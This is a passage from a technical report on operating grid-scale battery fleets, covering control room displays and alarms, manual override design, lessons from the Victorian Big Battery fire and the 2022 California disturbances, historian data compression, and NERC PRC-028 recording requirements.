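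British engineers also have to work across several systems. In July 2026 NESO listed five for its energy team, although it had been able to retire one of them by moving more services to the Open Balancing Platform. The platform can now display price lists for all units by type of service, so engineers comparing batteries have less need to gather this information from separate screens.

Two small pilot studies at Texas A&M University examined more closely where people direct their attention. Gooris and colleagues asked three people who knew the simulation to stand in for professional operators and keep a 42-bus test grid running after a simulated tornado disconnected three transmission lines. A bus is a point where lines, generators or loads connect. The participants first explained their thinking aloud and later repeated the exercise wearing eye-tracking glasses.

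When participants opened the window for controlling a generator, they looked at the area for entering a new setpoint about 38 times, for a total of 16.8 seconds, and at the generator's power limits about 12 times, for 3.6 seconds. They often asked for more power than the generator could produce, and got no extra power. Gooris and colleagues attribute this to the setpoint controls being more prominent than the limits.

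That explanation is reasonable, but people would look longer at the place where they type a number anyway. The pilot did not test a display with more prominent limits, so it is not evidence that moving them would prevent the mistake. For a battery, the sensible precaution is to show the limit inside the control itself. An engineer who enters 50 MW for an hour should immediately see that the battery can sustain that output for only 36 minutes.

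The other pilot compared a postdoctoral researcher with a first-year graduate student in a simulated tornado on a synthetic Texas grid. In *Eye Tracking Assisted Human Factor Analysis Platform for Power System Situational Awareness*, Mao, Idehen and colleagues (2022) report that the student spent 69.3% of the viewing time on one area in the middle of the map, with 65 of 77 fixations there. The postdoctoral researcher divided attention fairly evenly among four areas and adjusted nearby generation to keep a major line from overloading. The researchers suggest that the two may have differed because the student knew the simulation less well. Two people are far too few to separate the effects of experience, personal habit and display design, so the pilot is mainly useful for showing that eye tracking can reveal neglected parts of a screen.

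### Overview and detail

A control room cannot show every item in the table above for every battery at once, since 200 batteries with eight items each would mean 1,600 values. The International Society of Automation's standard ISA-101, first published in 2015, deals with this by arranging displays in levels, from an overview down to detailed and diagnostic screens. It was written for process plants such as refineries, so a grid operator has to adapt it.

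For a battery fleet, the top level could show the total power available in each direction, how long it would last, and how much energy is already committed. The next level might break these figures down by network area, since energy behind a congested line may not be usable elsewhere. A third level would list individual batteries with their deliverable energy and control mode. Temperatures and communication faults could sit at the bottom level for a system operator, but the asset operator would want them much higher.

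Totals can hide differences between units. Ten batteries that can each deliver 50 MW for six minutes hold 50 MWh in total. One 50 MW battery that can run at full power for an hour also holds 50 MWh, but it can provide only a tenth of the power. An overview could avoid this confusion by showing how much power the fleet can sustain for 15 minutes, 30 minutes and two hours.

Graphics can make patterns easier to spot. Mao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on a 118-bus test grid in which participants acknowledged voltage problems fastest when coloured contours marked them on the map. A similar map could show where stored energy is running low. But the result is about how quickly people notice a problem, and an engineer still needs exact figures to choose a setpoint.

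ISA-101 also calls for organisations to adopt a common design philosophy and style guide, so that a colour or symbol means the same thing on every screen. This is especially useful for batteries because some companies display discharging as a positive number and others as a negative one. Writing "charging" or "discharging" beside the number is an easy way to remove the ambiguity.

### Which alarms deserve attention

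Under ISA-18.2, the companion standard on alarms, a message is an alarm only if it reports an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. A message that a battery has reached its planned state of charge therefore belongs in a log. An alarm's priority should depend on how serious the consequences are and how much time is left to prevent them.

A low-charge alarm based on the time remaining, compared with the time needed to replace the battery's output, would work better than one fixed at 15% charge. A battery with 5 MWh left above its minimum charge when the fixed alarm sounds could run for six minutes at 50 MW or an hour at 5 MW. If the engineer needs 15 minutes to bring on a replacement, that alarm would come too late at 50 MW and possibly too early at 5 MW.

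ISA-18.2 suggests that an operator can usually handle about six alarms an hour, and treats more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. For one person watching 200 batteries, six an hour allows an average of one alarm per battery every 33 hours. A single communications fault affecting 40 sites would cause a flood if each site raised its own alarm. The system should group these alarms into one message that gives the failed link and the total megawatts affected. It should also show whether the alarm software is running, since operators in the 2003 North American blackout did not know that theirs had failed.

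The high-priority label is useful only if it is rare. The standard's usual guide is about 5% of alarms at high priority, 15% at medium and 80% at low. If a control room marks half its battery alarms as high priority, the operator has to work out which ones to handle first during the emergency.

### How much information is enough

There is a strong case for giving operators more information when they lack something essential. Even a skilled British engineer could not have worked out from a 50 MW declaration that a battery had 36 minutes left. Extra data can also help operators spot errors in the advice, such as energy that the optimiser has counted twice.

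Putting all the available information on the screen may overload operators. In work summarised by Afzal and colleagues, operators took longer to diagnose faults and clear alarms when they had too much or too little information, and too much slowed them more than too little. Another study found that more than half the alarms in nuclear control rooms were redundant and reduced operators' awareness. Busy operators may not hear a critical alarm. These findings come from other settings and do not establish a maximum number of values for a battery display.

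In process industry research, successful and unsuccessful participants looked around their screens in much the same way during normal operation. After a fault, the successful ones concentrated on the variables they needed and moved their eyes less between areas. Good displays might encourage this focus, though better operators may simply know where to look.

The most defensible approach is to show deliverable energy, time remaining, commitments and data quality next to the command, and keep everything else one click away. Values that would never change what the engineer does can stay off the main screen. When an exception occurs, the display should automatically show the relevant details. For example, a battery that rejects an instruction should appear with its current limits and last successful reading.

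A control room can test such a design before adopting it. Engineers could work through the same simulated evening with both the old and new displays, half of them starting with the new. At unannounced moments, the trainer would pause the simulation, hide the screens and ask which battery will run out first and when. Gooris and colleagues describe this method as widely validated, although it interrupts the work. The trainer should also record impossible commands and the time taken to correct them, because an engineer may remember the state of charge and still choose the wrong setpoint.

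## Designing the manual override

When the display shows that a battery will run out before the evening peak, the engineer needs a way to change the battery's operation. An override can be as small as lowering a setpoint by 5 MW or as large as disconnecting a whole site. Designers therefore have to decide who may use each kind of override and which automatic functions keep running during it.

### Kinds of override

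The table gives a reasonable division for a large grid battery, though local rules and contracts will change some of the details.

| Override | Who may use it | What it displaces | What must stay active |
|---|---|---|---|
| New setpoint | System operator, or asset operator within market rules | The optimiser's power level | Energy limits, frequency response, battery protection |
| Tighter limit | Either control room | Part of the optimiser's range | Dispatch inside the limit, battery protection |
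| Hold | Either control room | Planned charging or discharging | Frequency response, battery protection |
| Automatic to manual | Asset operator, after telling the system operator | All scheduled setpoints | Energy limits, frequency response, battery protection |
| Local control | Authorised technician on site | All remote commands | Measurements, cooling, battery protection |
| Emergency stop | Anyone on site who sees danger, or authorised control room staff | All charging and discharging | Measurements, cooling, fire detection, battery protection |

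A tighter limit is often the least disruptive choice. If a cooling fault means a 50 MW battery should stay below 30 MW, an engineer can enter that limit and the optimiser can keep trading within it. Switching to manual would also work, but someone would then have to enter every setpoint until the fault was repaired.

A "Hold" button needs a more exact label because it could mean holding the battery's output or holding its charge. The 50 MW battery described earlier had 30 MWh above its floor, so holding its output would bring it to that floor in 36 minutes. Holding its charge would reduce its output to about zero. These commands have almost opposite effects, so they need separate buttons.

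An emergency stop also differs from a setpoint of zero. The industry alliance SunSpec (2025) publishes a common set of data fields for controlling small generators and batteries. When a controller disables one of these fields, "permit enter service", a running unit trips and stays off. The unit can return only when voltage and frequency are within set ranges, and it may have to wait and then ramp up gradually. A setpoint of zero leaves the battery ready to respond, so it is the better choice for an engineer who only wants to correct a bad forecast.

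A stopped battery still contains energy, even after the site disconnects from the grid, and a damaged cell can still overheat.

### The Victorian Big Battery fire

A 2021 fire in Australia showed what can happen when a manual switch turns off too much. On 30 July, during commissioning of the Victorian Big Battery, the fire destroyed two Tesla Megapacks, battery units the size of shipping containers. The state safety regulator, Energy Safe Victoria, describes the incident in its *Statement of Technical Findings* (2021).

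A new Megapack took 24 hours to connect fully to the site's SCADA system, and until then operators did not have all its data. The Megapack that caught fire had been in service for only 13 hours when staff, who no longer needed it for commissioning, used a key lock to switch it to an off-line service mode. They operated the lock correctly, but this shut down the unit's telemetry (its remote measurements), cooling and battery protection, including a high voltage controller that could have fired a fuse to disconnect the faulty part.

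The most likely cause was a coolant leak that produced a short circuit and set fire to an electronic component. The heat started thermal runaway in a neighbouring battery compartment, meaning that the cells' own reactions kept heating them. The control facility received no alarms, and the fire spread to a second Megapack.

Energy Safe Victoria concluded that people or automatic equipment would probably have found and contained the first fault if there had been no gaps in monitoring and protection. The explanation of the cause relies largely on Tesla's own tests and re-creation of events, though the regulator also examined the scene, video and telemetry. The effect of the switch seems more certain than the cause. Victorian Big Battery's own notice, *Reenergisation testing to restart*, also describes a service mode that removed fault protections.

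The remedies dealt with both the late data and the key lock, because the key would still have cut off the data even with faster SCADA. New units now connect to SCADA in one hour, and staff must verify the connection before power flows. The high voltage controller stays in service when someone turns the key, and a revised procedure keeps telemetry running. A new alarm for loss of electrical isolation automatically takes the affected module out of service.

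### Which command wins

A battery may receive an engineer's setpoint while it is following a trading schedule and responding to low frequency. Its controller needs an order of priority for such cases. Schoenwald, McDowall and Nguyen (2026), in *Recommended Practice for Energy Storage Management Systems (ESMS) in Grid Applications*, give an example from work on IEEE P2688, a draft recommended practice:

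1. Maintenance mode
2. Capacity test
3. Black start (restarting a grid that has lost power)
4. Fast frequency response
5. Damping of power oscillations
6. External dispatch, meaning an operator's command
7. Reactive power, which supports voltage
8. Charging or discharging to restore the state of charge

The draft ranks an operator's command sixth in its order of priority. If an engineer has told a battery to charge at 50 MW and a large power station trips, frequency response can still reduce the charging. The engineer would normally want this, provided the display shows why the power has changed. It is harder to see why a capacity test should outrank both frequency response and the operator. A site that adopts this order should at least give the engineer a quick way to cancel a test. The draft has not gone to ballot, so the order may change.

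Battery protection is not on the list of eight modes, but in practice it has to rank above all of them. A separate IEEE standard covers battery management systems.

Maintenance mode disconnects every path through which power could flow. Schoenwald and colleagues add that the site's energy management system should not respond to remote commands in this mode, so that an engineer elsewhere cannot energise equipment that someone is repairing. The Victorian fire is a reason to block only incoming commands and keep sending measurements out.

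Published protocols supply the commands but leave much of their ranking to the designer. IEEE 1547-2018 covers generators and batteries connected to local distribution networks. SunSpec's guide to using its data fields with that standard (2025) lists a power limit, permission to enter service and an instruction to trip, along with monitoring of actual power, alarms and state of charge. The list omits a fixed charging or discharging setpoint, which SunSpec's wider specification includes.

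DNP3, a protocol common in utility SCADA systems, has a storage profile. Slay and Kolln (2026), in *IEEE std P1815.2*, trace it from a 2018 application note, through the MESA-DER industry specification, to a planned IEEE standard. The profile includes modes for running on a schedule, tracking load, limiting peaks and following the system operator's regulation signal. A site could easily enable two modes that require different power levels.

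Slay and Kolln also report that IEEE 1547.1, the companion standard on testing, contains errors in its DNP3 data points. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, has a framework for testing equipment against the 2018 note. A pass would show that the equipment interprets the commands correctly, but the site's own order of priority would still need testing.

### Request, permission and preview

A request for an override should identify the battery and give the power, direction, start time and end time. ISO-NE's *CROP.36005 Energy Storage Devices* (2025), the current storage procedure of New England's system operator, requires staff who accept new limits by telephone to ask for the battery's identification number and verify it. This check takes a few seconds and prevents a correct command from going to the wrong site.

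Permission to override can depend on the person and on the likely consequences. Energy Toolbase's *Override Commands* describes software for customers' battery sites that lets some users only view overrides and others create or cancel them. In New England, an owner can ask to run its battery at a level it chooses (self-dispatch). If the request raises no reliability concern, the generation operator decides whether to approve it. Otherwise, a security operator studies the effect on the network and the shift supervisor decides.

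The preview should show the effects of the command before anyone sends it. Suppose a 100 MW battery with a capacity of 200 MWh holds 120 MWh at three o'clock. It has a floor of 20 MWh and owes the grid 50 MWh from half past five, for the evening peak. Cloud has reduced solar output, and an engineer wants 100 MW from the battery for 45 minutes. Ignoring ramps, the calculation is:

*Energy above the floor: 120 − 20 = 100 MWh*

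*Energy the override uses: 100 MW × 0.75 hours = 75 MWh*

*Energy left for the peak: 100 − 75 = 25 MWh*

*Shortfall: 50 − 25 = 25 MWh*

The command would pass a power check, since the battery can produce 100 MW. It would also pass a simple energy check, because the battery would finish with 45 MWh, well above its floor. The problem appears only when the software subtracts the evening commitment.

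| Preview item | What the screen should say |
|---|---|
| Command | Discharge at 100 MW from 15:00 to 15:45 |
| Result | 45 MWh left, of which 25 MWh is above the floor |
| Conflict | 50 MWh due from 17:30; 25 MWh short |
| Uncertainty | Shortfall could be 15 to 35 MWh |
| Smaller command | 100 MW for 30 minutes, or 66 MW for 45 minutes |
| Recovery | Charge at 100 MW for 17 minutes, starting by 17:13 |

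The uncertainty is based on an assumed error of up to five percentage points, or 10 MWh, in the estimated state of charge. Restoring 25 MWh at 90% efficiency takes about 28 MWh from the grid. Recharging helps only if there is spare power before half past five, and the engineer may have better information about that than the software has.

An authorised engineer should be able to go ahead despite the warning. If 100 MW at three o'clock prevents a blackout, missing half the evening delivery may be worth it. The engineer can then start looking for the missing 25 MWh straight away.

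ISO New England checks a battery owner's self-dispatch request against the battery's operating limit and the capacity set aside for regulation. In one of its examples, a battery has an operating limit of 10 MW and has set aside up to 6 MW for regulation. A request to discharge at 3 MW is valid, since the total is 9 MW, but a request for 7 MW is not. This prevents the owner from using the same megawatts twice. However, the check allows requests above the output that the battery can sustain for an hour, so it does not protect energy needed later in the day.

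The preview can also go out of date. A battery discharging at 100 MW loses 10 MWh in six minutes, so the software should repeat the calculation when the engineer confirms. A button marked "Discharge Battery A at 100 MW" is safer than one marked "OK", because it gives the engineer a last chance to notice a wrong unit or direction. The same screen can include a field where the engineer enters a short reason for the audit trail.

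### Proof that the battery obeyed

Confirmation that a command has arrived is weak evidence that the battery has carried it out. Under SunSpec's specification, a controller can write a 90% power limit into the equipment while the separate "enable" field is off. Anyone reading the limit back will see 90%, but the equipment will not apply it.

Measured power is the best proof that a battery has followed a new setpoint. The screen might show "sent", then "accepted", then "at 100 MW", and raise an alarm if the output has not reached the target within the expected ramp time. Measured power may not show whether a new limit is active, because a battery running at 40 MW would stay below a 90 MW limit either way. The software therefore has to read back both the limit and the field that enables it.

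### Time-outs and lost communications

An override should end on time even if the engineer who sent it isn't there to cancel it. SunSpec's specification includes a reversion timer for this. The controller sends a setting, a duration in seconds and a fallback setting, and the equipment switches to the fallback when the time runs out. In the example, the engineer's software could send 100 MW, 2,700 seconds and a fallback of 0 MW. The equipment also reports the time remaining, which the display can show. The timer is optional, so a buyer has to check that the equipment includes it.

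Changing the output setting restarts the timer at its full length. Suppose that after 40 minutes the engineer reduces the output from 100 to 90 MW. The battery has discharged 67 MWh, and the timer now allows another 45 minutes, which would take 67.5 MWh more. The battery would reach its floor about 62 minutes after the start, with no usable energy left for the evening. The override screen should therefore store the end as a clock time and recalculate the duration after every change.

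Some overrides should not expire on a timer. If a technician has limited a 50 MW battery to 30 MW because its cooling has failed, the battery should not return to full power just because the timer ran out. A reminder to renew or remove the limit would be safer. An emergency stop should stay in force until someone has confirmed that the site is safe.

The equipment and its controller also need to know when communications have failed. One of SunSpec's control models, copied in the software library *sunspec 0.8.0* on Docs.rs, includes two counters called heartbeats. The equipment increases one every second, and the controller increases the other. If a counter stops changing, the other end can tell that something is wrong. The model does not specify what the equipment should do next, so the site has to decide.

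Cutting output straight to zero when a control link fails could be dangerous for a fleet of batteries, even if it seems safe for one. If 40 batteries, each discharging at 50 MW, lost the same link and cut to zero, the grid would lose 2,000 MW at once. It would usually be better for each battery to finish its current command within its energy limit and then ramp down gradually. Frequency response can continue throughout if it uses frequency measured at the site.

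A short time-out limits the damage when the engineer cannot cancel a command. The controller could refresh the setpoint every minute, with a five-minute time-out. If the link failed, a battery at 100 MW would deliver at most about 8 MWh before starting to ramp down. A planned shutdown can also use a time-out. S&C's *Instruction Sheet 1047-560* describes a controller for groups of small batteries that can stop controlling them and let their remote control time out.

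### Returning to automatic without a jump

While a person controls a battery, the automatic controller may keep calculating. For example, when the override ends, the battery might be discharging at 100 MW while the optimiser's schedule has it charging at 50 MW. Returning to automatic control immediately would swing the output by 150 MW.

Some controllers add up the difference between the target and the actual output over time. If such a controller keeps adding while its commands have no effect, it can build up a large correction and apply it all when it regains control. The usual solution is tracking, in which the automatic controller continually sets its own output equal to the battery's actual output during manual operation. If the battery is delivering 100 MW at the handover, the controller starts from 100 MW and ramps towards the schedule. The manual setpoint also needs to track the actual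 output in automatic mode, so that switching to manual does not restore an old value.

New England's dispatch software has a similar mode for units that are online but not following dispatch, such as a generator under test. According to ISO-NE's *CROP.36002 Redeclarations* (2024), a revision valid until January 2026, this mode sets the unit's upper and lower limits to its current output, so the software's desired dispatch point matches that output.

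At the Irish limit of 10 MW a minute, the 150 MW swing takes 15 minutes. During the first ten, output falls from 100 MW to zero and delivers another 8 MWh, which the preview should count. SunSpec's normal ramp setting covers increases in active power, so the designer also has to check how quickly the equipment reduces it.

The old schedule may no longer be possible after the override. SEMO says Irish control centres do not have to follow an infeasible plan, such as one that has a battery discharge without charging first. The optimiser should therefore recalculate the schedule from the remaining energy before it resumes control. If the battery cannot meet the evening commitment, it can stay at zero power while someone arranges a replacement.

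### New England's operator-override and reserve-down flags

ISO-NE's storage procedure, in force since August 2025, includes a manual override of an automatic calculation. Software updates each battery's charging and discharging limits every five minutes, or sooner if the inputs change. By default, the discharge limit is the power that the battery can sustain for an hour, and the battery also counts towards the grid's reserve.

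When a battery has less than an hour of energy left at full power, its owner can ask for its limit to be based on the power it can sustain for 15 minutes instead of one hour. The battery then no longer counts as reserve. A 50 MW battery with 10 MWh available would have a limit of 10 MW under the one-hour rule and 40 MW under the 15-minute rule.

The owner makes this choice by telephone, and an operator sets the "Participant Reserve Down Flag". Each day, the owner may make one call to start the arrangement and one to cancel it. A market manual revision from ISO-NE (2026), planned to take effect on 1 November, keeps this rule and also lets the owner call in manual limits if the automatic ones are wrong.

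The system operator has two controls, the "ISO Operator Override" and the "ISO Reserve Down Flag". The second appears only when the operator has ticked the first. Every four seconds, the software calculates the effective flag from these two controls, the owner's choice, the measured energy and the unit's operating limit. The operator can therefore override the owner's choice without erasing it.

Only the shift supervisor can change the rules behind the automatic limits in real time, on instructions from control room management or the IT department. It is sensible not to let operators do this, because an operator may need to correct one battery's status at once but rarely has time to work out how a new rule would affect every battery.

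Operators enforce the limit of two changes a day. A counter shows how many changes the owner has made, and operators must refuse a third and log the refusal. The software does not block a third change because it might be needed. The procedure has no steps for setting, ending or logging the operator's own override, although other documents or training may cover this.

### How overrides fail

The simplest failure is forgetting that a battery is in manual mode. In the SunSpec control model that Docs.rs reproduces, someone must explicitly end local mode before remote control can resume. A remote controller can read the mode but not change it. This protects a technician working on the equipment, but if the technician leaves without ending local mode, the control room cannot dispatch the battery.

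One switch may not be enough. A SunSpec battery model copied on Rust Digger has its own field for local or remote control, so a technician could return the inverter to remote control but leave the battery under local control.

Manual limits can linger in the same way. In New England, a limit an owner declares stays in force until the owner changes it. Under ISO-NE's 2024 procedure, a reduced maximum that will outlast the shift goes through the separate process for forced outages, which makes it harder to overlook. A control room could also list every active override at shift handover, with its age and owner. Operators also need regular practice in manual control so that they understand what an unusual mode on the screen means.

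Correcting a mode that someone forgot to change can put a wrong date in the record. If staff in New England find that a unit has the wrong online or offline status, they use the data historian, the alarms or a call to the owner to establish when the status really changed. If it changed that day, they have to enter the previous day's date, because the market database does not recognise a change dated today.

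Conflicts between controllers are harder to spot, because each may be working correctly. On Energy Toolbase's system, a new command cancels any earlier one that overlaps it. In the company's example, a user schedules a battery to discharge at 100 kW from 17:00 to 21:00, and a minute later sends a command to charge from 20:30 to 22:00. The commands overlap for only 30 minutes, but the software cancels the whole four-hour discharge. The same rule applies to commands from the company's virtual power plant controller, which coordinates many batteries, so that controller can cancel a person's override by sending a later command that overlaps it.

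A safer rule would rank commands by source and require the user's confirmation before cancelling one. ISO-NE uses reason codes for a similar purpose. Automatic updates do not overwrite a limit coded "ISO Imposed". When staff manually limit a battery's charging, they must choose a code other than "ESD" (energy storage device), presumably so that automatic updates do not overwrite that limit either. With the "ESD" code, the limit might last only until the next automatic update, at most five minutes later.

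An override can also work correctly at the site without being reported to the market system. Suppose a technician puts a 50 MW battery into local control at zero output. If nobody updates its status, the market software may still count 50 MW of reserve and dispatch other units on that basis. Operators would discover the shortage only when they called on the reserve.

New England's control modes reduce this risk by linking a unit's status to its reserve. A unit that is offline and unavailable counts for 0 MW of reserve, as does a generator that is online but not dispatchable. But separate programs can treat the same instruction differently. When an operator holds back a generator's output to preserve reserve, the main dispatch software uses the reduced value as a maximum, while another program, listed as CD SPD, ignores it.

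Late entries can also affect payments. If staff take longer than one five-minute pricing interval to enter a change, they have to log a correction so the forecaster can amend the data. An override screen that automatically sends the new mode and limits to the market system would avoid most of these corrections, because the engineer would not have to enter the change twice.

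## Recording measurements in a historian

A historian stores measurements, while forecasts and decisions belong in the audit trail. The historian's chart of a battery's output is partly a reconstruction, though it looks complete. The equipment takes readings only at intervals, and filters discard some of them before they reach the archive. Anyone using the chart as evidence needs to know what could be missing.

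### Tags, timestamps and quality flags

Each measured quantity, such as the power at a battery's grid connection or the temperature of one module, has its own tag. Each entry under a tag has a value, a timestamp and a quality flag, for example "48.7 MW, 17:40:04, good".

*Stale Data Detection*, an undated user guide to grid SCADA software, lists flags for values that are old, out of range or replaced at the remote end, and for failed telemetry. The historian has to store the flag with the value. Otherwise, a figure someone typed in during a repair will later look like a measurement.

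The scan rate is how often the software reads each value. One scan every four seconds gives 21,600 readings per tag per day.

If the link to the historian fails, a computer at the site can hold the readings in a buffer and send them once the link returns. At a site with 200 tags, a one-hour failure leaves 180,000 readings waiting. The readings keep their original timestamps, so they fill the gap in the chart when they arrive. This can mislead an investigator, because the chart shows values that nobody in the control room could see at the time. Storing the arrival time beside the measurement time avoids the problem.

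Catching up on older data can also fail. Rockwell Automation's *Data transfer issues* warns that restarting a transfer may interrupt the data because the current archive cannot accept old timestamps.

### Why clocks have to agree

Suppose a control room sends a command at 17:40:01 and the battery's inverters trip a second later. If the site's clock is three seconds slow, the site will record the trip at 17:39:59. The combined record then shows the battery tripping before the command, and an investigator might wrongly rule the command out as the cause.

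Many sites take their time from GPS satellites and distribute it over the local network. Dajewski (2025), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes how this went wrong in a grid control system. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the continent's grid reliability standards. Staff replaced a failed GPS clock with one that was 1,024 weeks (almost 20 years) behind, and the workstations began to show different times. When staff forced the servers to use the new clock the next day, they lost monitoring and control.

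An error of 1,024 weeks leaves the time of day and the day of the week correct, so someone glancing at the clock might miss it. Dajewski recommends checking both the date and the time after any change to a time source. The company had its servers use each other and the network switches as trusted time sources, and designed a replacement system with four GPS clocks.

Comparing several time sources is worthwhile because even a very good one can fail. *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus* (2025) reports that an atomic clock feeding time servers at the US standards institute jumped by about 10 milliseconds. An error of that size would not matter in a historian that records every four seconds, but it could reverse the recorded order in which two circuit breakers opened.

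### Exception reporting and swinging-door compression

Exception reporting filters readings before they reach the historian. The software at the site sends a new value only if it differs from the last one sent by more than a set band. AVEVA's *Exception reporting* (2025) explains that the software feeding the company's PI historian also sends the reading just before the change. Without that reading, if a battery sat at 10 MW for an hour and then jumped to 50 MW, a chart joining the two stored points would show a slow ramp lasting the whole hour.

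Compression filters the readings again as they enter the archive. The usual method, swinging-door compression, drops a reading if a straight line between its neighbours would reproduce it closely enough. AVEVA's *Compression testing* (2025) sets out the procedure, which always holds the newest reading back until the next one arrives:

1. Draw two lines from the last stored value, one passing above the held reading by the tolerance and the other passing below it by the same amount.
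2. When a new reading arrives, calculate the slope from the last stored value to the new reading.
3. If that slope lies between the two lines, discard the held reading and hold the new one instead. Redraw the lines, but never let them open wider than before.
4. If the slope lies outside the lines, store the held reading and start again from there.

The two lines resemble a pair of doors closing as readings arrive, which gives the method its name.

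Take readings of 10.0, 10.4, 10.9, 14.0 and 11.0 MW, four seconds apart, with a tolerance of 0.5 MW. The historian has stored 10.0 and is holding 10.4, so the limits are:

*Upper: (10.4 + 0.5 − 10.0) ÷ 4 = 0.225 MW per second*

*Lower: (10.4 − 0.5 − 10.0) ÷ 4 = −0.025 MW per second*

| New reading | Allowed slope, MW per second | Actual slope, MW per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9 MW at 8 seconds | −0.025 to 0.225 | 0.113 | Discard 10.4 |
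| 14.0 MW at 12 seconds | 0.050 to 0.175 | 0.333 | Store 10.9 |
| 11.0 MW at 16 seconds | 0.650 to 0.900 | 0.013 | Store 14.0 |

The archive now contains 10.0, 10.9 and 14.0 MW, and the historian is holding 11.0 MW until the next reading. A chart drawn from the stored values shows 10.45 MW at four seconds, only 0.05 MW above the discarded reading. The historian kept the 14.0 MW peak because a straight line between the readings on either side would not come near it.

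Exception reporting with a 0.5 MW band would give the same archive in this case. The 10.4 reading falls inside the band, but the software sends it along with the 10.9 reading, and compression then drops it.

Setpoints need different treatment because they change in steps. If an engineer raises a setpoint from zero to 50 MW, the chart should show a vertical jump. AVEVA's software has a "Step" setting for these tags, which replaces the slope test with a comparison against the last stored value.

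The main evidence on how compression affects later analysis comes from process plants, not batteries. In *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004) compressed three uncompressed records of liquid flow, each nearly three hours long, by different amounts. Compression changed the average, reduced the variation and could distort the size of a brief event. The researchers advise using archived data with caution if at least a third of the original readings remain, and not using it for such analyses if fewer remain. Only five of 21 tags from a chemical company's archive met that threshold, and the most heavily compressed had kept about one reading in 94.

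Thornhill and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too strict for a setpoint that stays at 50 MW for hours. It matters more for a battery's measured power, because a small error in average power becomes an error in the energy delivered.

### What happens between two scans

Compression can only remove readings that the equipment has taken, so a historian can miss a brief change between scans even with compression switched off. For example, a battery delivering 10 MW when the grid's frequency dips might jump to 40 MW one second after a scan and return to 10 MW two seconds later. The scans before and after the jump both read 10 MW, so the historian records a flat line.

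The response delivers only about 17 kWh of extra energy, too little to show up in the state of charge of a large battery. If such responses start at random moments, a four-second scan will miss half of them. When a scan catches one, a single high reading gives little idea of how long it lasted. The 14.0 MW peak in the compression example could have been a brief spike or a rise lasting almost eight seconds.

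A historian that records measurements every four seconds cannot show whether a battery met the one-second deadline for full delivery in NESO's fastest services, so checking this requires a faster instrument.

### Disturbance recorders and event logs

Large plants can have three kinds of equipment for recording fast events. A fault recorder captures voltage and current waveforms for a couple of seconds when triggered. A dynamic disturbance recorder runs continuously at a lower rate. A sequence-of-events log records each change of state, such as a breaker opening, with a precise time. The rates below for these three are the minimums in NERC's standard for inverter-based plants, on a 60 Hz grid.

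| Record | Typical detail | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Historian | One reading every 4 seconds | Did the battery follow its schedule, and how much energy was left? |
| Dynamic disturbance recorder | 60 values a second | How did power, voltage and frequency change during the disturbance? |
| Fault recorder | 3,840 samples a second, for 2 seconds | What did the inverters face at the moment of the fault? |
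| Sequence-of-events log | One entry per change | Which device acted first, and with what fault code? |

None of these records can replace the others. A fault recorder may prove that voltage collapsed before a battery tripped, but its two seconds of data will not show that the battery had been overheating all afternoon.

After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, investigators could not establish why some generating units had tripped, because the owners had no fault records. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes this finding from the report by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The investigators also struggled to work out the exact order of events because some data lacked accurate enough timestamps. These findings concern generation in general, but an earlier inquiry in California found similar gaps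 at battery sites.

### The 2022 California battery disturbances

NERC and WECC's *2022 California Battery Energy Storage System Disturbances* (2023) examines two events that it calls the first major ones involving batteries. WECC is the regional reliability body for western North America. On 9 March 2022, a circuit breaker failed at a gas plant, and the protection cleared the resulting fault in about 75 milliseconds. The batteries should have kept running, but three battery sites lost a total of 124 MW. On 6 April, a fault at a new battery plant led to an unexpected loss of 498 MW from solar and battery sites.

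The fault in March lasted about 0.08 seconds, and the grid's frequency took around 12 seconds to reach its lowest point. A historian with a four-second scan interval could have recorded the drop in frequency but would probably have missed the fault that caused it.

None of the battery sites met CAISO's requirement to record data every 10 milliseconds. They also had no waveforms from individual inverters, because nobody had enabled the inverters' fast logging. At several sites, the meter froze on its last value when the fault began. CAISO's own SCADA data was of little use for some sites because it combined their output with that of other sites.

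Plant C, a 250 MW battery, was charging in April when its power dropped. The owner said that the battery was nearly full and had slowed down normally, with no inverter fault. But the log had repeated the same value for a few seconds around the disturbance. When the log began updating again, it showed that charging power had fallen and reactive power consumption had risen at the same moment. NERC and WECC thought this suggested that a few inverters had tripped, but they could not confirm it and classed the result as inconclusive.

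At Plant B, power fell by 26 MW, but the owner reported that only five of the 45 inverters had tripped. The plant has a capacity of about 2.6 MW per inverter, so five of them could account for only half the loss. Plant A's metering had failed a few minutes before the April event.

Poor fault codes caused further confusion. Most of the inverters at Plant D recorded only that all their internal modules were off-line, without giving the cause. Some owners recorded trips lasting tens of seconds as "momentary cessation", a controlled pause that some inverters make during a voltage dip. NERC and WECC recommend recording the codes from individual modules, where the protection operates.

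CAISO sent the owners notices of breach and later reported that they had corrected the recording problems. All but one of the sites also received software upgrades, and the upgraded sites performed better in a disturbance in February 2023. This is encouraging, but a single event is limited evidence.

### What PRC-028 requires

In October 2023, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to write new standards for inverter-based plants, which include batteries, solar farms and many wind farms. *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (Henry, 2026) lists PRC-028 among the resulting standards. The current version, PRC-028-1, took effect on 1 April 2025.

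NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources* makes plant owners responsible for all three kinds of fast record. Fault recordings must start at least two cycles before the trigger and last at least two seconds. Event logs must cover the main circuit breakers and, for newer inverters, every fault code and alarm. Most clocks must be within one millisecond of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), but inverter clocks may be off by up to 100 milliseconds. Owners must be able to retrieve the data for 20 days and supply it within 15 days of a request. If a recorder fails, they have 90 days to repair it or submit a repair plan.

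NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) phases in these duties, and WECC's *PRC 28 29 and 30 Timelines* gives the resulting calendar dates. In the table, "larger" means plants in NERC's Bulk Electric System category, and "smaller" means other plants of at least 20 MVA that connect at 60 kV or above.

| Plant | Deadline for recording and data duties | Start of duty to fix failed recorders |
|---|---|---|
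| Larger, operating by 1 April 2025 | Half of an owner's plants by 31 December 2028, all by 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2026 |
| Larger, newer | Start of commercial operation or 31 July 2026, whichever is later | 1 January 2026 |
| Smaller, operating by 15 May 2026 | 1 January 2030 | 1 April 2027 |
| Smaller, newer | Start of commercial operation or 31 July 2026, whichever is later | 1 April 2027 |

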